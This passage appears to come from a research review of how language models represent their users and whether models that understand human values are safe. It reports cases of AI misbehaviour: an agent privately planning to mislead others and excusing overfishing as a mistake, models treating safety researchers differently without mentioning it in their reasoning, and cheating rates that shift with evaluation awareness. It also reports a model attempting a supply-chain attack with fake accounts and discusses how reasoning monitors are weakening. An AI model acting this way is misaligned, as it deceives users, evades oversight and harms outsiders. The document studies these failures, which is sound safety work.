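| Group | Qwen | OLMo |
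|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the first month, Qwen's antisocial agent caught 23 tons on average while the others caught 10. In every run, it privately planned to mislead the others. In one run, it decided to exceed the agreed limit by an amount small enough to pass as a mistake, and afterwards told the others it hadn't meant to.

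Groups of five prosocial models also did worse than groups of five original ones, so training on the documents seems to have damaged cooperation regardless of their message. Some trained models answered with text in the style of their documents instead of a catch. Kumar and colleagues gave the Qwen models extra training to reduce this problem, but it didn't fully fix it. The comparison between one prosocial and one antisocial agent is more reliable because both had the same training.

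### Beliefs about people or the model's own character?

The antisocial model's behaviour at the lake may have little to do with what it expected of others. A suspicious but decent agent might catch fish early for fear that the others would take them, but it would have no reason to prepare excuses, as the model did. The training also changed how the model behaved outside these games. On a questionnaire about Machiavellian behaviour, it chose the Machiavellian option 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model, and its average rating on a test of alignment fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. It may have learned that AI users exploit people, or it may have learned to exploit people itself.

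Training a model on reactions that come from a belief about the self can also change its judgements about other people. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about the self, for instance that one is incapable. The models then expressed that belief more often in other kinds of response, such as explanations of events. In the three models the researchers tested for judgements about other people, those judgements shifted by similar amounts, including judgements about someone who never appeared in the training text. Kumar and colleagues may have found the reverse effect, in which descriptions of other people changed the model's own conduct.

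The researchers tested several simpler explanations. The antisocial documents might have taught the model how a bad assistant behaves, so they wrote a new set that avoided describing assistants' behaviour. Most of the effects remained, though some amounts in the trust game changed. Documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern, in which the model rarely endorsed the antisocial account of users and 5 of 15 groups survived with it as the fifth agent. Sad stories about frosts and other misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't make the model suspicious of users either, so gloomy text alone doesn't explain the suspicion.

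They also tried to undo changes in the model's character by limiting how far its activations could drift from those of a normal assistant, and by steering along directions associated with personas such as "caregiver" and "saboteur". The prosocial and antisocial models still sent different amounts. This counts against the simplest version of the character explanation, but only for the directions they tried.

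Researchers could learn more by combining the two kinds of test. They could write into the antisocial model the belief that a particular user means well, then see how it treats that user. If it becomes as trusting as the prosocial model, its beliefs about people caused the difference. If it still plans to deceive the user, the training changed something else.

### From usage reports to training data

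AI companies publish reports on how people use their chatbots and separate reports on fraud and other misuse. Journalists and users write their own accounts, and much of this text will probably become training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people use models, reports describe that use, and the reports shape how the next models treat people.

A small amount of text may be enough to change what a model believes about its users. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, Qwen endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone. That 1% was about 130 different documents, and the model saw each about three times. But this was a short extra round of training, and all the antisocial documents gave the same account of users. Real reports disagree and form a tiny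 part of the text used in pre-training. The experiment also used simulated partners, so it doesn't show how much a real user would notice.

There is little sign so far that current models expect the worst of users. When Kumar and colleagues asked five frontier models to estimate users' motives, all five gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement. An early version of OLMo put more weight on finishing tasks, while the final version put more on self-advancement, so later training may change a social prior, as text about users can.

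A model should start with an accurate prior about people and revise it as evidence about the individual comes in. Training it on flattering accounts of users would be a poor solution, since the prosocial model continued to send money to people who had repeatedly kept it. Usage reports can't easily supply an accurate prior either, because what people ask for reveals very little about why they ask. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to screen their original list of 1,675 scenarios, and it classified 97% as ones that could plausibly serve any of the four motives.

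## Does a model say how it sees the user?

The easiest way to find out what a model believes about its user is to ask it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for mentions of the user. Outsiders can use both checks on commercial models whose activations they can't see. But a model may not report a belief that affects its behaviour, and its reports may be wrong.

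### Asking directly

A small experiment tested whether Llama-3.2-3B detects when one user replaces another mid-conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations in which the user's age group changes after two messages. In one, a boy asks about dinosaurs, then says it's his bedtime and hands the computer to his mother. A probe for age switched to the new group almost immediately if users announced the change, but otherwise took up to two turns on average, depending on the group.

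The probe may only have been tracking vocabulary. It was trained on the role-played conversations on which Garg's word counter did so well, and in one unannounced change of user, the messages go from teddy bears to project deadlines. A harder test would have the boy mention his mother but keep typing himself.

The model's answers were much less accurate than the probe's. When asked which of four age groups a user belonged to, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's real age. Steering towards the right group made its answers more accurate, but steering towards "adult" could make a model answer "adult" regardless of which group it had inferred. Llama-3.2-3B is also very small by current standards, and a larger model might answer the question better.

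### Predicting its own behaviour

A user might care less about what a model believes than about how it will treat them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations and twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicted those rates, and the researchers calculated how well the predictions correlated with its behaviour:

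| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

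Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Other models' behavior was a better guide to where it would give in than its own prediction.

These correlations could be low because there is little about each model to know. If all models give in on the same subjects, knowledge of models in general is enough. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share left for self-knowledge to explain is at most

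1 − (r / c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, that is 0.56. The share was about 0.04 on tests of which subjects a model finds hard, so failure there means little, but about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow policies. On the two policy tests, models predicted themselves somewhat better than they predicted agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so the advantage probably isn't self-knowledge.

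The only reliable effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions about a generic agent. Asking a model which of two situations would make it misbehave more worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22 from a description alone. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

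None of these tests asked models how they see a user, but researchers could use the same controls to study that. For example, if a chatbot tells a woman that it assumes nothing about her income, researchers could ask it what AI assistants in general would assume about her, and ask other chatbots what they assume. If those answers predict the prices the first chatbot suggests as well as its own statement does, the statement contains no special information about how it sees her.

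### 280 users

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives the model the user's account email address. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses the address to test whether Claude treats people differently when it recognises them, on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter.

The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70. The first group contained well-known people in AI, 23 of them safety researchers. The second had the same employers as the first but ordinary, invented names. The third contained celebrities such as Usain Bolt, and the fourth was a sample of invented ordinary Americans. In the main setting, Claude received the user's email address and a memory file with their name and job. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people, though it sometimes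 added that it wasn't sure the user was that person.

Each identity then sent the same requests, about 100 for each of four tasks. In the first, Claude said what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the list, and how confident it was that it would really do so. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question. In the third, it graded an assistant's answer from 1 to 10. The fourth used borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Sonnet 5 did the rest.

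On average, the differences were small. With famous people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often in the dilemmas and 10 points more often on borderline requests. It refused about as often as it did with ordinary users.

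For some people the differences were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users and very unlikely to be chance. Claude also reasoned 25 points more often. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the octopus argument, Claude showed suspicion 14 points more often on borderline requests and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Eight of the ten people with the largest overall effects were safety researchers. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had intended this treatment, and consider it an accident of training.

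Claude was suspicious of Askell 7.3 points less often on average, but the drop was 11 points with an email address she has published and 3.3 points with one the researchers made up. Ordinary users' rates had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the smaller drop could easily be chance.

In the control groups, celebrities had almost no effect on Claude's confidence, so fame alone isn't the cause. Unknown people with AI employers shifted its answers in the same direction as famous people in AI, but by less, so both the employer and the name seem to matter. However, the researchers had picked these tasks after a pilot showed effects on them. Some tasks with clearer right answers showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating.

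### Other models

Zhong and colleagues repeated the dilemmas and grading with 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users. With Askell, 22 models were less confident, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Either 21 or 22 models gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer, and no model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Newer models didn't consistently show larger or smaller effects.

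They also ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, without Claude Code. Famous people in AI lowered its confidence by 1.4 to 1.6 points, about as much as they had lowered Claude's, and safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places. But Eliezer Yudkowsky came first and Askell only 45th. Second place went to an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His supposed employer may explain his rank, but so may chance, since a few of 280 identities are likely to score unusually high. Either way, comparing 24 models on Askell alone probably understates how strongly some of them react to other people.

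### What the written reasoning leaves out

Claude almost never wrote anything like "this is a well-known safety researcher, so I should be modest", which would have let anyone reading its reasoning catch the effect. Another model checked 14,066 trials from the main run and found a mention of the user's identity in 0.84% of them. The rate may be somewhat higher in trials where Claude reasoned, because the figure counts trials without reasoning as having no mention. Anthropic also provides only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which could omit a passing remark.

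A second experiment, which doesn't depend on finding mentions, switched Claude's reasoning off. The effect of famous AI people on Claude's confidence was still 80% to 83% as large. So most of the effect doesn't need written reasoning, and a complete transcript might not have revealed it.

Stating the user's expertise had a different effect. When the memory file described an unknown Anthropic employee as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points. For some of these identities, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 48% of responses and who the user was in 25%. When Claude answered without reasoning, its confidence fell by 1.7 points. A model may therefore reason openly about a job description but react to a familiar name without mentioning it, so a check that detects the first reaction could miss the second.

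Newer models mention the user less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned Askell's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, though their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63%. Changes in how companies summarise reasoning could explain part of the decline in GPT and Claude, but are less likely to explain the decline in GLM and DeepSeek, whose weights are public.

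In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading models' reasoning as a safety check but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since tracked that opportunity in tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

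According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, GPT-6 Astra could skip written working and still solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning. But recognising a name in an email address takes very little reasoning, so beliefs about users are among the easiest for a model to leave unwritten.

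### When the model suspects a test

None of the 280 people sent Claude anything, so a model was correct to suspect that a researcher was using Amanda Askell's name, rather than believe she was the user. The two reactions are hard to separate even in principle, because many safety researchers test models. Claude may have become less confident because it recognised Askell, or because her name made a test seem more likely.

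Most tests of how models see people share this difficulty. If a researcher sends a chatbot Elif's message about Toronto and the bakery, the chatbot may infer that Elif is invented and that someone wants to see how it handles conflicting values. That is a more accurate view of the user, but the answer then reveals little about how the chatbot would advise a real Elif. The same suspicion could make a model look worse than it is. Sun and colleagues counted invented details about a user's apartment as errors, but inventing them is reasonable if the model takes the request for a writing exercise. The problem affects survey prediction less, since the right answer is the same whether or not the question is a test.

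Current models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model may consider this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measure that comes closer to showing an effect on behavior. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

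To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change the suspicion. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing mentions of a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method is less useful for a model that no longer writes down its suspicions.

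Researchers can also edit the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap.

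*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions. These findings may be compatible with the result above despite the apparent conflict, because the line about the benchmark also gave a purpose, measuring agent behaviour.

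All six models also did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest for the models whose reasoning most often gave the wrong purpose for a test. Similarly, in a test of social understanding, a model that treats the letter to Ruth as a test of whether it recommends professional help may add a bereavement helpline number, and so fail a test of whether it noticed her relief.

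Suspicion can also be mistaken, with worse consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

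### Remedies and their limits

Zhong and colleagues suggest that tests with made-up names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real identities. Using real names can reveal special treatment of well-known people, but this is only a partial remedy, since most users aren't well known and an invented ordinary name is already realistic for them. Special treatment of well-known people still matters because some of them are safety researchers, who often try out models informally. If a model is more modest with them than with the public, their impressions of it will be misleading. To check for this, they could repeat some of their conversations from an account that doesn't identify them.

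Developers can leave the user's identity out of the prompt where it shouldn't matter. Instructions are a less reliable fix. Asking a model to grade objectively narrowed but didn't close the grading gap between famous and ordinary users. Three of four detailed marking guides closed it, but the longest didn't.

To check whether a model's advice changes when it treats a conversation as a test, researchers can run the same conversation with and without signs of an evaluation, and with different stated purposes. If the advice to Elif stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on whether the model treats the conversation as a test. But the model may treat every version as a test, and then its answers could match each other and still differ from what a real user gets. Comparison with real use is better evidence. *AI and My Values* avoided much of the problem by having people talk to a chatbot about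 their own lives for a month, and Hsu and Arnesen's comparison could be extended from safety decisions to advice. Both approaches require users' consent or careful protection of their data, and researchers can't as easily change one fact at a time in a real user's situation.

Researchers can compare what a model says about a user with the belief its behaviour reveals and with what a probe or activation decoder finds. If the model says it has no view of the user's nationality, but a decoder outputs "French" and the model then suggests renewing a driving licence in Lyon, its statement is probably incomplete. If only the decoder indicates "French", its output may be a guess. Steering could then show whether the belief affects the model's answers, though Neplenbroek and colleagues found that removing a belief is harder than replacing one. The comparison is hardest for the latest GPT and Claude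 models, where it would be most useful, because they rarely mention the user in their reasoning and only their developers can read their activations.

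## Is a system that understands human values therefore safe?

A chatbot could describe Elif's values perfectly and be honest about its model of her, but still give her harmful advice if her interests had no influence on what it wrote. AI safety researchers were arguing about this possibility long before chatbots could describe a person's values. They mostly had in mind superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person.

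### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the danger with a mother trapped in a burning building. You ask a powerful machine to get her away from the building, and it throws her out. His colleague Nate Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might match people's intentions poorly.

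In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made much of this problem easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 can explain why throwing someone out of a building is a bad way to rescue them. Barnett expected that models would soon judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could then ask a model how good any outcome is and use its answers as the function that value identification requires. This would not work if the model knew what people value but lied or stayed silent.

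Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected two problems to be hard, specifying human values and making a system pursue them, and that the first now looked nearly solved. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that making a system care would be easy.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people's judgements. Yudkowsky distinguished between getting something into a system's predictions and getting it into its preferences. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but has a much bigger problem.

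Bensinger explained why preferences might be harder to train than beliefs. A false belief tends to cause mistakes in many tasks, and training on any of them tends to correct it, but a wrong preference may cause no mistakes. Suppose developers want a system to make as many diamonds as possible, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that making diamonds is the best way to be allowed to continue, it will make diamonds throughout training, and its developers will see nothing to correct.

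*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* describes a similar problem. When parents punish a child for stealing a cookie, the child might learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". A five-year-old who keeps getting caught unexpectedly could settle on "never steal" and never revise it. An AI system that can tell when people are watching has less reason to settle on that rule, and current models often suspect that they are being tested.

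Critics of MIRI's position pointed out that developers choose what to reward in training, so they can penalise a bad preference as easily as a false belief, as long as the preference affects behaviour during training. A model that learned never to lie could also learn exceptions, such as lying to protect someone from a murderer. Critics also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts people's preferences and doesn't share them. For a system that only writes answers, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are almost the same thing.

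The two arguments seem right about different cases. Training can correct preferences that show in everyday behaviour, but Bensinger is concerned about preferences that make no visible difference until a system has the power to act on them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* presents a more optimistic view than Yudkowsky and Soares do of whether systems with alien motives could be reliable enough outside their training conditions, but it describes relying on this with smarter-than-human systems as extremely dangerous.

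### Two meanings of "human values"

Some of the dispute is about what MIRI used to say, and both sides cite Soares's paper. Soares recalled writing in it that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Barnett quoted a passage from it about how hard it would be to safely extract preferences from a model of a human.

The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked about ordinary situations. MIRI's writers often meant what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected and argued about it for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can simply report those values. Soares argued that it is easy to know someone should call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre, and that the hard part is finding goals that would still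 be good if an extremely powerful system pursued them.

Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute. Yudkowsky has written that he is asking only for a system that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not for one with perfect values. He has also suggested first building systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients. Ordinary judgement should help a lot with such a task, so Barnett had good reason to count GPT-4 as progress.

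Bensinger replied that people can already make human-level judgements, so a machine that matches them has to offer something more. One critic of Barnett compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. But a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation. A language model can judge thousands of plans an hour, and developers could build it into the system that makes the plans. That is an advantage if its judgements remain reliable when the system searches for plans that score well.

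### Searching for a high score

Suppose a model gives each plan a score S, which is the plan's true value V plus an error e:

S = V + e

The model's error may be small for most plans, but a system that picks the plan with the highest score will favour those the model badly overrates. If the model badly overrates one plan in 1,000, a person who considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of coming across one of these. A system that considers a million plans will come across about 1,000. If any of them scores higher than every good plan, the system will choose a bad one.

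In the burning building, one such plan would be to leave your mother inside and fake a phone call in which she tells you she is safe. A judge who heard only the call would give this plan full marks. Better values or moral judgement wouldn't help, because the judge lacks information about what happened.

Barnett accepts that human-level judgements could fail when a superintelligent system optimises for them, and that people would need better methods of oversight. So the two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, but they still disagree about how much of the original problem remains.

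### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect capable systems to learn human concepts without anyone teaching them. A container of gas has far too many molecules to track, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters about it from a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. If X is the full detail of one part of the world, Y is something far away, and f(X) is a short summary of X, then

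P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

Once you have the summary, the remaining detail tells you almost nothing more about distant things. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners, including people and AI systems, will form roughly the same summaries because the world makes them useful. The concept "tree" is probably one of these summaries, and "what people value" might be another. The finding that small models connect value concepts with stories and decisions fits this idea, although those models learned from human writing, which already uses our concepts.

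Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a system has a concept of human values. Wentworth imagines a system with unlimited computing power that predicts everything by simulating physics at the lowest level. It could predict what you will say tomorrow without any internal variable that stands for you, let alone for your values. Real systems don't have enough computing power for this and have to use summaries, but their summaries may differ from ours. A system might share our concept of an electron but have nothing like our concept of "easy to understand", which depends on how much effort something takes us.

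Even if a system understands what people value, training still has to make that its goal. Training could instead teach it to seek people's approval, a similar goal that fits the training data better whenever raters make mistakes. If an answer fools the raters into rating it highly, that rating fits the goal of seeking approval but not the goal of promoting what people value.

A more capable system doesn't automatically make this easier. Suppose that, given everything a system has learned, specifying "what people value" takes 20 bits of information and specifying "what people approve of" takes 15. Suppose also that each extra bit makes training half as likely to produce a goal. Approval is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the intended goal. If a better model of the world reduces the two figures to 10 and 5 bits, approval is still 32 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows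 how to measure the real ones, but they illustrate why Barnett's opponents weren't reassured by human values becoming easier to specify, since the intended goal has to become easier to specify relative to its rivals.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe how a good model of people could make an AI system's reports less trustworthy. In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and the vault's owners watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to the owners.

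The search might find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft internally. To use that information, the owners train a "reporter", which takes a question and the predictor's internal state as input and outputs an answer. They train it on cases where they are confident of the right answer.

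At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator finds out from the internal state whether the diamond is there. A human simulator works out what the owners would believe after watching the video, and reports that:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
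| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The owners can label only the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get those right. If the third case gets into the training data, the owners will label it "it's there", and training will favour the simulator.

More cameras help with known tricks, but the simulator can then report what people with more cameras would believe. Developers could also penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, since simulating a person sounds harder than looking up a fact. But if the predictor already has an accurate model of its owners, the simulator can reuse it to produce these false reports with less computation.

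Christiano, Cotra and Xu sought a method that works even in the worst case, and their argument doesn't show how often training produces a human simulator. Evidence from small language models is mixed. Qwen3-8B handled a user's beliefs partly separately from the truth, so a reporter may be able to distinguish them. But models reading stories about a cup stored the cup's true colour and its believed colour in largely the same place, so a carelessly designed reporter could confuse them. Sycophancy is a familiar, milder form of the problem.

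### A real person on the other side

Claude Mythos 5's attempted attack during AISI's July 2026 test provided some evidence that a capable system can know an action is harmful and do it anyway, a possibility that had for years been only hypothetical. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

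In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that others rely on. It submitted the code to a stranger's project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code, using simulated tools. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

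With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. So the model was using the summary, but the instruction affected its behaviour much more than the information that a real person would be harmed.

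This looks like knowing without caring, but the model may also have failed to apply what it knew. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked about the maintainer after every turn, Mythos 5 answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored that conclusion. For example, models treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers keep such files.

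Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. If they are right, a system's goals can distort its picture of people, so we can't fully separate the accuracy of that picture from those goals. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in other incidents involving its models, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

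The mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on what the models were asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

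| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
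| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, but its reasoning suggests that it might have if the attack had been easier. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model cares about the people it could harm. The newer Anthropic models gave better reasons, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the scenario tested alignment than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. They may have improved, or learned to recognise the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have been treating anyone in the scenario as real.

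### Persuasion

An AI system's knowledge of people can be dangerous even if the system has no bad goals of its own, because people can use the system to influence others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

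In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. A fraudster could use the same ability to raise money for a fake charity.

The results are stronger evidence that AI systems can persuade people than that they understand them. The systems' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they can provide and how fast. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length, so the systems may not have understood their listeners any better than the experts did. The chatbot that learned to mislead only the gullible ones among its simulated users is a clearer example of a system using its model of a person against them, though on a much smaller scale.

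### What would change each side's mind

Barnett invited his opponents to name a moral judgement that people can make but that models won't be able to make by 2028. Soares saw little point in this, because he and Barnett don't disagree about whether models can match ordinary people's answers. Another benchmark of everyday moral questions would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

Soares named one result he didn't expect. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He would be impressed if it pointed out how hard it is to list human values and proposed an indirect approach, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. But he considers this only loosely related to the main problem. A good answer would show insight into that problem without showing that the model cares about people.

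A more direct test would use one model's judgements as the reward for training a second, more capable system. Researchers would have the second system search increasingly hard for high-scoring outcomes, and people with full knowledge of what happened would inspect the highest-scoring ones. If these outcomes stayed good, MIRI's side should worry less about relying on everyday judgements. If they got worse as their scores rose, Barnett's side should conclude that human-level judgement isn't enough for this purpose. The test only works for systems whose outcomes people can still inspect, so it couldn't fully answer a worry about superintelligence.

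MIRI's side should become more confident that systems care if models refuse to harm people even when the harm would help with the task, would be easy to cause and seems unlikely to be discovered. The models would have to keep refusing when they show no sign of suspecting a test. Optimists should become less confident that systems care if developers train models specifically to avoid attacks like the one by Mythos 5, but more capable versions still carry out such attacks in unfamiliar situations while correctly describing the harm.

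Researchers could also recreate the vault problem on a small scale by setting up cases where they know the truth but the people who label the training data have been deceived. They would then check whether the trained reporter gives the truth or repeats the labellers' mistake. If reporters kept giving the truth as models improved, that would be good news for both sides, because people could then use a system's knowledge to check its behaviour.
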